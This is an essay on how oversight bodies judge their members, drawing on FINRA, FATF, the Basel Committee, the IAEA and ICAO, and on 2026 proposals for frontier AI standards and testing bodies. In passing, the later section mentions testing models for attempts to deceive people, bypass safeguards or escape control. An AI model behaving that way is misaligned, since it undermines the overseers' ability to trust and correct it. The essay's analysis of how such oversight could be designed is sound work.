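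Member firms elect some of FINRA's board, but its by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside. FINRA's staff examine the firms and bring cases. If a firm contests a case, a FINRA hearing officer and two people with experience in the industry usually decide it. The firm can then appeal to a FINRA council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and finally to a court, so people from the industry judge one another but don't make the final decision.

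FINRA also names the firms it disciplines. Its January list includes SG Americas Securities, which accepted a censure and a $90,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings (FINRA, 2026). Customers can look up any firm in an online database. Neither Responsible Care nor INPO offered the public anything like this.

FINRA's *Key Statistics* show that in 2024 it filed 730 new disciplinary actions, expelled 4 firms, suspended 4, and barred 182 people from the industry. From 2020 to 2024 it expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people. So FINRA does use its strongest penalties, expulsion and barring, but mostly against individuals.

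The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counts cases differently and found 431 in 2025, down 22% from 552 the year before, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million because of a single $26 million fine against the broker Robinhood, without which they would have fallen by 15%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. The number of fines of $1 million or more dropped from 15 to 10, as InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* reports, and the money FINRA ordered firms to return to harmed customers fell by 35%.

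InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) quotes an analysis of the 2025 figures that described a "significant reining-in" of enforcement. Cases could have fallen because FINRA became more lenient, because brokers behaved better, or because FINRA dropped trivial cases, and the figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud is a clearer failure. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's own board found that its staff had missed several chances to investigate the fraud, partly because they doubted that the products he sold were within FINRA's authority.

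Executives at small firms have complained privately for years that FINRA goes after them because they lack the money and influence to fight back, according to InvestmentNews. FINRA does punish large firms, and its *News Releases & Statements* page includes a $20 million fine for UBS. But a large firm can pay that and stay in business, while the same page announces the expulsion of Reid & Rudiger and a ban on its cofounders. An AI body that got most of its dues from two or three developers would face the same suspicion, and the suspicion would be more justified.

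FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a financial motive to impose them. It publishes a yearly account of how it uses the money, most recently in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, which is a sensible precaution for any body funded partly by penalties.

The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA, and can reduce or cancel its penalties on appeal. Appeals protect members from overly harsh treatment, but nobody can appeal a decision by FINRA not to bring a case. If FINRA is too lenient, the SEC can investigate and punish a broker itself. An AI body with an excellent appeals process could still leave every member unpunished if no public authority could open its own case.

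### Expulsion and the Alpine ruling

The Alpine Securities case raised the legal question of how quickly a self-regulatory body may expel a member, its strongest penalty. FINRA accused Alpine, a brokerage, of repeatedly breaking an earlier order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, arguing among other things that Congress can't let a private organisation exercise government power without government supervision, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine.

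On 22 November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled partly in Alpine's favour. As Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains, FINRA may not expel the firm in such a proceeding until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review has run out. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled broker has to close its securities business at once, and a later victory at the SEC can't bring it back.

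The decision was narrow and preliminary, based on Alpine's likelihood of success. The three judges agreed on it but split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The court let FINRA continue the expedited proceeding as long as it didn't carry out an expulsion, according to Wood Smith Henning & Berman's *Challenging FINRA's Authority*.

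For an AI body, the Alpine ruling matters most if a law makes membership compulsory. A voluntary club that expels a developer isn't exercising government power, so the doctrine would hardly apply to it. If developers needed membership to sell their models, the body would probably have to wait for a public authority's review before expelling anyone. That could take months, during which a dangerous model might cause harm. A short suspension of one model might be easier to defend, because the company could survive it and a reviewer could reverse it. But the ruling doesn't settle whether a private body could order one without prior review.

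### When a punishment becomes a boycott

Industry bodies often say competition law is why they don't punish members. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to cut off another company can be an illegal *group boycott*. A company that wins such a case receives three times its losses. King and Lenox partly attribute the chemical association's leniency toward its members to these rules.

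In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court considered a certification program similar to one an AI evaluation body might run. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal of approval to those it judged safe. It twice refused the seal to Radiant Burners, and gas suppliers in the association then refused to provide gas for the company's product. Radiant Burners alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act. *Hydrolevel*, decided two decades later, involved similar facts.

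An association can't escape antitrust liability just by showing that it meant well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because it regarded that as a question for Congress. A court could reject the same defense from AI companies that agreed to delay all their releases for safety.

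The law restricts expulsion less than trade associations sometimes imply. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled a retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal, and that courts should normally ask first whether the cooperative had market power or controlled something that companies needed to compete. The FTC, which enforces competition law, says American regulators are increasingly aware of the benefits of self-regulation.

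By this test, the Chemical Manufacturers Association could probably have expelled a few members safely, since a chemical company didn't need to be a member to make or sell anything. But the company also lost little by leaving because, as Nash observes, companies can get many of the benefits of a trade association's lobbying without joining. The association would have lost the company's dues. This isn't proof, but money seems at least as good an explanation for the lack of expulsions as antitrust law.

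If a voluntary AI body such as the Frontier Model Forum ever tried to punish a member, expulsion would be legally safest when membership was worth little, but it would then also be a weak penalty. Expulsion would be a serious threat if cloud providers and large customers refused to deal with non-members, but the expelled developer would then have a much stronger boycott claim.

The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* argues that competition law is a bigger concern for oil companies than for regulated utilities, and the National Commission accepted that oil executives would want assurances before they set up anything like INPO. AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect because they compete on price and release dates.

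### What a statute can protect

A law can reduce a private body's risk of antitrust liability, but American courts have generally wanted a public authority to supervise the body in return. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone and teleprinter lines to a Texas broker, and wouldn't tell him why. Although federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, the Supreme Court let the broker sue under antitrust law, largely because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC much wider control over self-regulatory organisations' rules and penalties, and courts have since been more willing to exempt conduct that the SEC supervises from antitrust law.

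North Carolina created a dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, and the board told people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. It argued that it was immune from antitrust law because it was a state agency. The US Supreme Court rejected this in 2015 because market participants controlled the board and the state hadn't actively supervised it. If a state gave AI developers the power to license one another, their licensing body would also lack immunity unless state officials actually reviewed its decisions.

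Congress has also passed a weaker protection. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the authorities of its work pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case, and courts must weigh the benefits of its conduct against the harm to competition. The law covers writing standards and checking products against them. It doesn't protect participating companies, so a developer that used the process to keep out a rival would still risk paying triple damages.

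Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it brings benefits such as technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in place. Better safety might count as a benefit, but the companies have to prove it.

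The International Skating Union had a conflict of interest because it organised competitions itself and could ban skaters, even for life, for taking part in events it hadn't authorised. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice upheld a finding that this broke competition law. The Court required a body with such power to apply clear, objective and non-discriminatory criteria and to keep its penalties proportionate. An AI body would be in much the same position if its members sold their own models and also decided which other models could reach the market.

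An international body would need protection from antitrust law in more than one jurisdiction. Even if Congress exempted it from American antitrust law, a developer it expelled could still complain to the European Commission or sue in a European court, where the exemption would be no defence.

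## Intergovernmental bodies that judge member states

FINRA can end a broker's business because federal law requires the broker to belong. No similar law binds national governments, but several international bodies still judge their member states and publish the results. Four are often cited as models for AI: the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering; the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) includes expert case studies of all four. Microsoft has an interest in which model governments choose, because the resulting body might judge its products.

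Companies have no vote in any of these bodies. Their governments do, and may want to protect their own banks or airlines.

### How FATF gets from a report to a list

The G7 governments set up FATF in 1989, and 38 countries and territories now belong to it. FATF (2025) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its wider network, most of which have no vote in its plenary, the meeting of all members. Its standard has 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers.

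FATF checks whether a member follows its recommendations through a *mutual evaluation*, in which experts from other countries and FATF staff visit the member country. As Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains, the team rates the country's laws and institutions on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. It also rates how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, from high to low.

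The assessed country comments on two drafts and can argue its case before the plenary. But under the procedures in FATF (2024), the plenary can order changes to the report only by consensus, so a country that dislikes a rating has to persuade the other members to soften it. Under GATT, the losing country could block a whole report by itself. The FATF rule protects reports less than the WTO's reverse consensus does, because the plenary must still adopt the report.

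The ratings determine how closely FATF follows the country afterwards. A single low rating for effectiveness, or five ratings of partially compliant, puts it in *enhanced follow-up*, where experts analyse its progress after about three years. Six low ratings for effectiveness, or fifteen ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant, are enough to send it to the review group that handles FATF's public lists.

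A country under review usually gets a year to fix the main problems. If it doesn't, FATF agrees a plan with its government and publicly adds it to the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. FATF can put a country on the "blacklist" if it won't commit to its plan or makes too little progress. FATF then asks its members to have their banks take extra care with that country, and in the worst cases calls for countermeasures. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the blacklist in October 2026 consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

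The numerical criteria only start this process. FATF lists a country through a public statement, which requires consensus in the plenary. People familiar with FATF's discussions have said that in practice it takes three or four objectors to block a proposal, so a country can't prevent its own listing alone but might with the support of a few allies. If members disagree about a country that is already on a list, it stays there.

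A FATF listing costs a country money even though FATF doesn't fine anyone. Banks may ask more questions about the country's payments or stop handling them, and national regulators may require extra checks. The effect varies with national law. For instance, American banks' legal obligations come from US rules, and a grey listing doesn't by itself require them to investigate every customer with a connection to the country.

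### Turkey, South Africa and Russia

FATF put two of its own members on the grey list, Turkey in October 2021 and South Africa in February 2023. Turkey came off in June 2024. South Africa came off in October 2025 after completing its action plan, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025).

The current rules are in one respect harder on members than on non-members. A member with bad enough results goes into active review, while a poor country with a small financial sector may wait in a pool. FATF (2022) presents the revised process as a way to target the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system.

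Russia's case was different because FATF acted over the invasion of Ukraine. It announced the suspension of Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion (FATF 2023). FATF's president said it was the first time the body had suspended a member, Dawn reported. Russia lost access to meetings and documents but still had to apply the standards and pay its contributions.

Russia also kept the right to take part in the process that determines whether it has fixed the deficiencies in its own system, according to the law firm Debevoise (2023). This is fair if it lets Russia answer the findings, but less fair if it gives Russia a say in the decision.

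Ukraine wanted FATF to blacklist Russia as well, but FATF again declined in October 2024, according to Ukrinform's *Russia not added to FATF 'blacklist' again; membership remains suspended*. AML Intelligence reports that Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then FATF's president, said suspension and listing were independent processes and that a listing results from deficiencies in a country's financial system.

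That is a principled answer, but FATF had already described dangers of the relevant kind. In February 2024, it expressed concern about ransomware attacks and Russia's growing financial links with countries subject to countermeasures (FATF 2024). Any delegation with direct knowledge of a substantial threat can nominate a country for review. The more likely obstacle to blacklisting Russia was the need for consensus in a plenary that includes China and India. Unlike suspension, which kept Russian officials out of meetings, blacklisting would have put pressure on every member's banks to cut back their Russian business.

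### The United States and the thresholds

In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant with its recommendation on the transparency of company ownership. American shell companies could hide who owned them, which makes it easier to launder money or evade sanctions. Congress then passed a law requiring most companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2024 FATF raised the rating to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

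A year later the Treasury exempted American companies and American owners from reporting. National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026) reports that the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and will delete the information it had already collected about Americans. Domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports by then. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes FATF's estimate that the remaining rule covers 11,667 foreign companies a year, compared with the 32 million companies the original rule was meant to cover.

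FATF (2026) published its new evaluation after a visit in March and again rated the United States low on company ownership. It also gave a low rating for supervision outside the financial sector, because lawyers, accountants and estate agents are still not covered by comprehensive rules. But the country got a high or substantial rating on nine of the 11 outcomes and met or largely met 30 of the 40 recommendations, according to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). FATF put the country in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main deficiencies. The Treasury's press release emphasised that FATF had recognised the American system as effective.

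FATF applied its existing thresholds when it kept the United States off the grey list. The country had two low ratings, far below the threshold of six, and ten weak ratings on the recommendations, below the threshold of 15. If there was any leniency, it came earlier, when the members chose the thresholds.

FATF began a review of its procedures in 2019. One proposal would have sent any member with a single low rating to the review group, and then to the grey list if it didn't fix the problem within a year. This rule would have applied to the United States because of its 2016 result. Britain and several regional bodies supported the proposal, but other members blocked it. One person involved thought the objections sounded self-interested. However, the members didn't protect themselves throughout, since they lowered another threshold from 20 weak ratings on the recommendations to 15.

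Giles Thomson, then a British official, complained during that review that FATF put too little pressure on countries with serious problems in one or two areas. He was FATF's president when it published the American evaluation, and he urged the United States to close its gaps while calling its system a world leader in many respects.

Fixed thresholds also give countries an obvious incentive to fight over individual ratings, because evaluators have to use judgement and a single rating can decide whether a country is put in enhanced follow-up. Canada's 2026 evaluation contained four partially compliant ratings and five moderate ratings for effectiveness. Under the 2024 procedures, one more of either would have put Canada in enhanced follow-up, though it may be a coincidence that it fell just short of both thresholds.

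### The Basel Committee's grade for the European Union

Brookings offers FATF and the Basel Committee as models for AI. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a larger set of rich countries than the G7, founded the Committee in 1974 after the German bank Herstatt failed. Brookings incorrectly writes that the G7 created it after the 2008 financial crisis. After that crisis, the Committee issued Basel III, a tougher standard for how much capital banks must hold against losses.

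The Basel Committee began publishing its assessments of members' rules only in October 2012, according to Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*. By then supervisors had been working together for almost 38 years. A new body of AI regulators might not have built up that much trust when it first had to criticise a member.

The Basel Committee has no power to make banking law, so each member turns the Committee's standard into its own rules. A team then compares those rules with the standard, component by component, and gives an overall grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. On 5 December 2014 the Committee published the results for the EU and the United States. Its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) covered the nine EU countries that were Committee members, including Germany, France and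 Britain, and gave the EU an overall grade of materially non-compliant.

Eight of the EU's 14 components were compliant and four were largely compliant, according to Mondaq (2014). The rules on banks' own models of credit risk were materially non-compliant, and those on counterparty risk (the risk that the other side of a trade fails to pay) were non-compliant. Regulation Tomorrow attributes the worst grade to an exemption that lets banks hold less capital against certain derivatives. The exemption keeps these contracts cheaper for companies that use them to protect themselves against, say, currency movements.

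The United States also had two materially non-compliant components but got an overall grade of largely compliant. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States* explains that this grade applies when a country misses only minor provisions and the differences have a limited effect on financial stability or fair competition. The team had to judge what counted as minor, which left some room for leniency. Still, the EU, unlike the United States, had a component in the lowest grade.

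The EU's bad grade is good evidence that a body can publish a bad grade for its strongest members. The EU was home to 14 of the 30 banks that regulators considered most important to the world's financial system, more than any other jurisdiction (World Economic Forum, *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules*, 2014). By contrast, six places assessed in 2013 and 2014 (Singapore, Switzerland, China, Brazil, Australia and Canada) were all found compliant.

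The grade seems to have had little effect. Fitch, a credit rating agency, said that fixing all the major problems would require amending EU law (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). The EU has since amended that law more than once, but its 2024 revision kept the exemption for derivatives. The Committee had welcomed a European commitment to move closer to the standard, but the example it gave was a limit on favourable treatment of government debt that the EU had adopted before the assessment (Bancherul.ro's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* reprints the statement).

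No foreign regulator shut European banks out because of the grade. The grade could in theory have raised those banks' costs, since Fitch thought compliance would help restore investors' confidence in how they measure risk, but investors could already read the EU's rules for themselves. Brookings is right that national regulators enforce Basel III, but they enforce their own version of it, including any exemptions.

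### The IAEA's votes on Iran

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. Its inspectors report to the agency's director general, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board can find a country in non-compliance by a simple majority of votes cast, not counting abstentions. It found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and 2025.

| Date | What the Board did about Iran | For | Against | Abstained |
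|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found it in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported it to the UN Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2024 | Censured it for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| June 2025 | Found it in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| September 2026 | Reported it to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

None of these resolutions would have passed if the Board had required consensus. In 2025 the Board acted on a report the agency had sent to members on 31 May. The resolution, quoted by Kyabram Free Press, cited Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) lists China, Russia and Burkina Faso as the three countries that voted against it. After the 2026 vote, Iran complained that the Board had again acted without consensus. It had,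 but the Board's rules do not require consensus.

The IAEA Board took 15 months after the second finding to refer the case to the Security Council because the referral needed a separate resolution, as The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains. An AI body could avoid some of this delay if its rules required it to send findings to national regulators automatically.

After the 2006 referral, the Security Council's permanent members agreed on sanctions, and the first followed that December. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), new sanctions were unlikely in 2026 because Russia and China could veto them. So a body that gives its own members no veto can still depend on an outside authority that does.

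Western governments had already got around that veto once. The Security Council resolution endorsing the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran said that, after a complaint, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed. Russia and China rejected the result as illegitimate but could not veto it. The clause worked like reverse consensus, and the members had agreed to it ten years earlier, when they still wanted a deal.

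Iran has responded to the Board by withholding access. After a further resolution in November 2025, it cancelled an agreement to resume inspections at sites that Israel and the United States had bombed (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The effect of the Board's votes can't be separated from that of the war, because Israel began bombing the day after the June 2025 finding and Iran says that airstrikes make inspections impossible.

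### South Korea in 2004

In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had carried out secret nuclear experiments. They had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. A tiny part of that uranium was enriched to 77%, not far below the level used in weapons. South Korea should have declared this work, and the agency's director general called its failure to do so a matter of serious concern.

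The Board discussed the case that November and ended with a statement by its chair. It made no finding of non-compliance and did not involve the Security Council.

There were good reasons to treat South Korea more gently than Iran. The quantities were far too small for a bomb, the government had reported the experiments itself and was cooperating, and inspectors found no sign that the work had continued. Iran had hidden a much larger programme for about 18 years. A harsh response could also have discouraged other states from confessing.

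But these are reasons for a mild penalty, not evidence that South Korea had complied. The Board could have found a breach, noted that South Korea had corrected it and taken no further action. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, later criticised the decision as a bad precedent. South Korea was also an American ally, and a formal finding might have embarrassed the US government while it was pressing for action against Iran and North Korea. We can't tell from one case how much the alliance mattered, because nearly everything else about South Korea also favoured leniency.

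### ICAO's red flags

ICAO is the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. It audits how well each government supervises its own airlines, airports and air traffic control. ICAO reports that it had audited 187 states, or 97% of its members, by January 2025.

ICAO declares a *significant safety concern* when a government lets an airline or other operator keep its licence without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate safety risk. It puts a red flag next to the country's name on its public results page. The other member states don't vote on this. According to ICAO, each government has already signed an agreement accepting that ICAO will publish its results and flag any serious concern the government doesn't fix quickly.

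The programme's early results were largely confidential until ICAO reversed its policy, a change covered in FlightGlobal's *ICAO U-turn paves way for national safety records to be made public*. According to AeroSafety World (2008), every member state had agreed by mid-2008 to publish results from the round of audits then under way, although for some this meant a one-page chart.

ICAO also audits aviation security, which covers threats such as hijacking, but it gives those results only to member states, since details of the gaps could help an attacker. According to ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns*, members receive two charts showing how far a state has put the rules into practice. An AI evaluation body could likewise publish its findings but withhold jailbreaks that work.

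A red flag from ICAO doesn't ground any aircraft, so penalties come from other governments, which control who may fly to their airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes its own assessment of a foreign country's oversight. If the country fails, its airlines can't add new routes to the United States. The European Commission keeps a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU at all, and it can ban every airline from a country whose authorities are too weak. The Commission considers ICAO's audits along with other evidence.

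ICAO gave Thailand a safety red flag in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating later that year. Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand’s Safety ‘Red Flag’* (2017) reports that ICAO removed the flag in October 2017, after Thailand got help from a subsidiary of the British aviation regulator. The FAA didn't restore Thailand's rating until April 2025, while the EU never banned Thailand's airlines over the matter. Each authority reached its own conclusion, so an airline could meet one regulator's demands and still lose business elsewhere.

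These authorities have interests too. A ban on foreign airlines can help domestic ones, and a government may hesitate to offend an important trading partner. The FAA has nevertheless downgraded the safety ratings of large countries, including India in 2014 and Mexico in 2021.

### What the bodies that acted had in common

| | FATF | Basel Committee | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the member? | Experts from other countries, with FATF staff | Experts from other members, with Committee staff | The agency's inspectors | ICAO's auditors |
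| What turns the result into a judgement? | Numerical thresholds, then consensus for a public listing | A grading method | A majority vote | A fixed definition, which members accepted in advance |
| Who can make it costly? | Banks and national regulators | Investors, perhaps | The Security Council and individual governments | Aviation authorities in other countries |

In all four, someone other than the accused member drafts the finding. The member can correct mistakes and argue, but it has to start from that draft. In the Kimberley Process, by contrast, a review mission could not visit without the accused country's consent.

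The decision rule matters most at the stage where members might protect one another. The IAEA Board could act against Iran because it decides by majority, and three opponents weren't enough to stop it. ICAO can flag a country because its members don't vote on the decision. FATF's thresholds also limit members' ability to protect one another until the decision to list a country, which requires consensus. None of these rules forces a body to act. The IAEA Board had the same majority rule in 2004 and chose not to use it against South Korea.

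Finally, a judgement has to reach somebody who can penalise the state concerned. ICAO is the best example, since a country that ignores a red flag may have its airlines shut out of valuable markets. The Basel Committee is the weakest, since the EU could ignore part of its standard and keep supervising banks much as before.

As with INPO's insurer, the members don't have to vote for the penalty themselves, which probably makes honest findings easier. But the body can't control how outsiders respond to its findings, and they may do nothing or punish a country more than the findings justify.

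### Whether powerful members got gentler treatment

The bodies often criticised powerful members, and in the following three cases the member could not suppress the finding. The Basel Committee gave the EU the worst overall grade it had issued up to that point. FATF twice rated the United States low on company ownership. ICAO flagged Russia in 2022 after the country let its airlines keep flying leased aircraft that were still registered in other countries.

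Powerful members more often avoided the consequences. FATF listed 65 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2020, none of them G7 countries. Better laws and richer regulators explain part of this, but the members also rejected the rule that would have caught the United States. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept the full inspections that apply to other members, so the IAEA Board has had little occasion to judge them. In both cases, powerful members benefited from how states wrote the rules and didn't need to break them.

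Some findings that look lenient may be accurate. ICAO audited the FAA while American politicians were criticising the agency's oversight of Boeing, and found no significant safety concern, according to The Air Current. ICAO reserves that term for a specific failure that creates an immediate risk, so a regulator can have serious problems without meeting the definition. The finding is therefore not necessarily a sign of deference to the United States.

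Russia is the main exception, since FATF suspended it and ICAO flagged it. By 2022 many Western governments had already cut much of their trade with Russia, so they gave up little by acting against it. Outsiders are an unreliable check on the strongest members because they would lose more by acting against them. A bank loses little if it stops handling payments from a small grey-listed country, but it can't easily stop dealing with the United States. Customers who depend on a leading AI developer might be just as reluctant to act on a finding against it.

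## Proposed frontier AI bodies compared

Within about five weeks in June and July 2026, the heads of three leading developers each published a plan for a new frontier AI body that drew on existing ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took FINRA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI named the IAEA among others. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted outside scrutiny of AI models before release and wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say.

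None of the three plans had produced a working body by early December 2026. Governments and legislatures have also made proposals, and American state laws on licensing evaluators are the furthest advanced.

### An industry-funded body, with or without the government

Hassabis published his plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He wants the United States to set up a standards body that industry would mostly pay for and the federal government would oversee. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open.

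At first, the developer would share such a model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or bypass safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

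The main attraction is speed, since the body could revise its tests every three months, while an ISO standard takes at least 18 months to write. Industry money could also pay for specialists and computing power that CAISI may not be able to afford. TechCentral points out that a developer would face a published protocol before release, whereas Anthropic got an overnight order in June.

The body would write its first tests in consultation with developers. Hassabis wants it to build up its own secret tests later, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. He doesn't say who would decide that the tests were "effective and robust" enough to become compulsory. A company that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by repeatedly finding fault with the tests.

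The composition of the board is also less settled than press coverage suggests. The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and one of each would satisfy that description. The promise of an independent majority comes from an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Neither the essay nor the interview says who would appoint these members, and a majority chosen by the companies would be a much weaker safeguard against conflicts of interest.

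Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, according to unnamed people who spoke to The Information, but the order stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese account of The Information's story, attributes the delay to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

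The companies' proposed body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which OpenAI has partly confirmed on the record. On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to work with other labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Six days later, OpenAI said it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else about SAFA, including its tentative name, comes from The Information's unnamed sources.

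By their account, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was still no public sign of a launch or a charter.

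Certifying auditors could be SAFA's most important power, because the companies under audit would then influence who is qualified to audit them. The reported candidates for scientific adviser show how small the pool of experts is. One is Beth Barnes, who runs METR, so she could advise the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. Another is Paul Christiano, who already has roles at the OpenAI Foundation and CAISI. The sources said the group had not yet approached some candidates, and either of these two might refuse.

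There is still a decent case for SAFA. It doesn't need an act of Congress, and a common rule for reporting incidents would be an improvement even if SAFA never punished anyone. SAFA could also supply the common standard that auditors under the White House Accord lack, although it would come too late for the first appointments.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. Many already exist, and OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* mentions the Forum, the ISO/IEC committee SC 42, a government-led consortium and Appia, an effort to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries.

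### A federal agency that can block a release

In June, before the other two had published, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure by companies was no longer enough. He wants compulsory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if testing showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

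Anthropic's draft legislation, summarised on its page *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Developers would publish summaries of their own tests, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of them.

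Of the developers' plans, this one does the most to address conflicts of interest when decisions are made, because the companies have no seat or vote. A public agency also avoids the antitrust problem that rivals would face if they stopped each other's releases. Because the power covers only four risks, an official would struggle to use it against a chatbot whose politics they disliked.

The conflict of interest remains at an earlier step, the choice of evaluator. Anthropic's summary says developers should "engage" at least one qualified evaluator, which suggests each company would choose its own. The Gujarat trial is a good reason to be wary of that. The summary also suggests policymakers could start with a "lighter-touch approach", which developers could argue for keeping indefinitely.

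Anthropic says it will back the proposal with substantial money, but Congress hasn't enacted it. OpenAI's plan for federal law doesn't go as far as Amodei's central idea. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes the plan as saying that CAISI should evaluate models and recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments". OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory, so the government would know about a dangerous model but would need some other power to stop it. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic accepts this only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal.

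### Two international plans

Altman presented his idea to government leaders at the G7 summit on 17 June and then in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him describing a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Government representatives and independent experts would take part. Altman wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules", not a few companies in San Francisco (reprinted in Reece, 2026).

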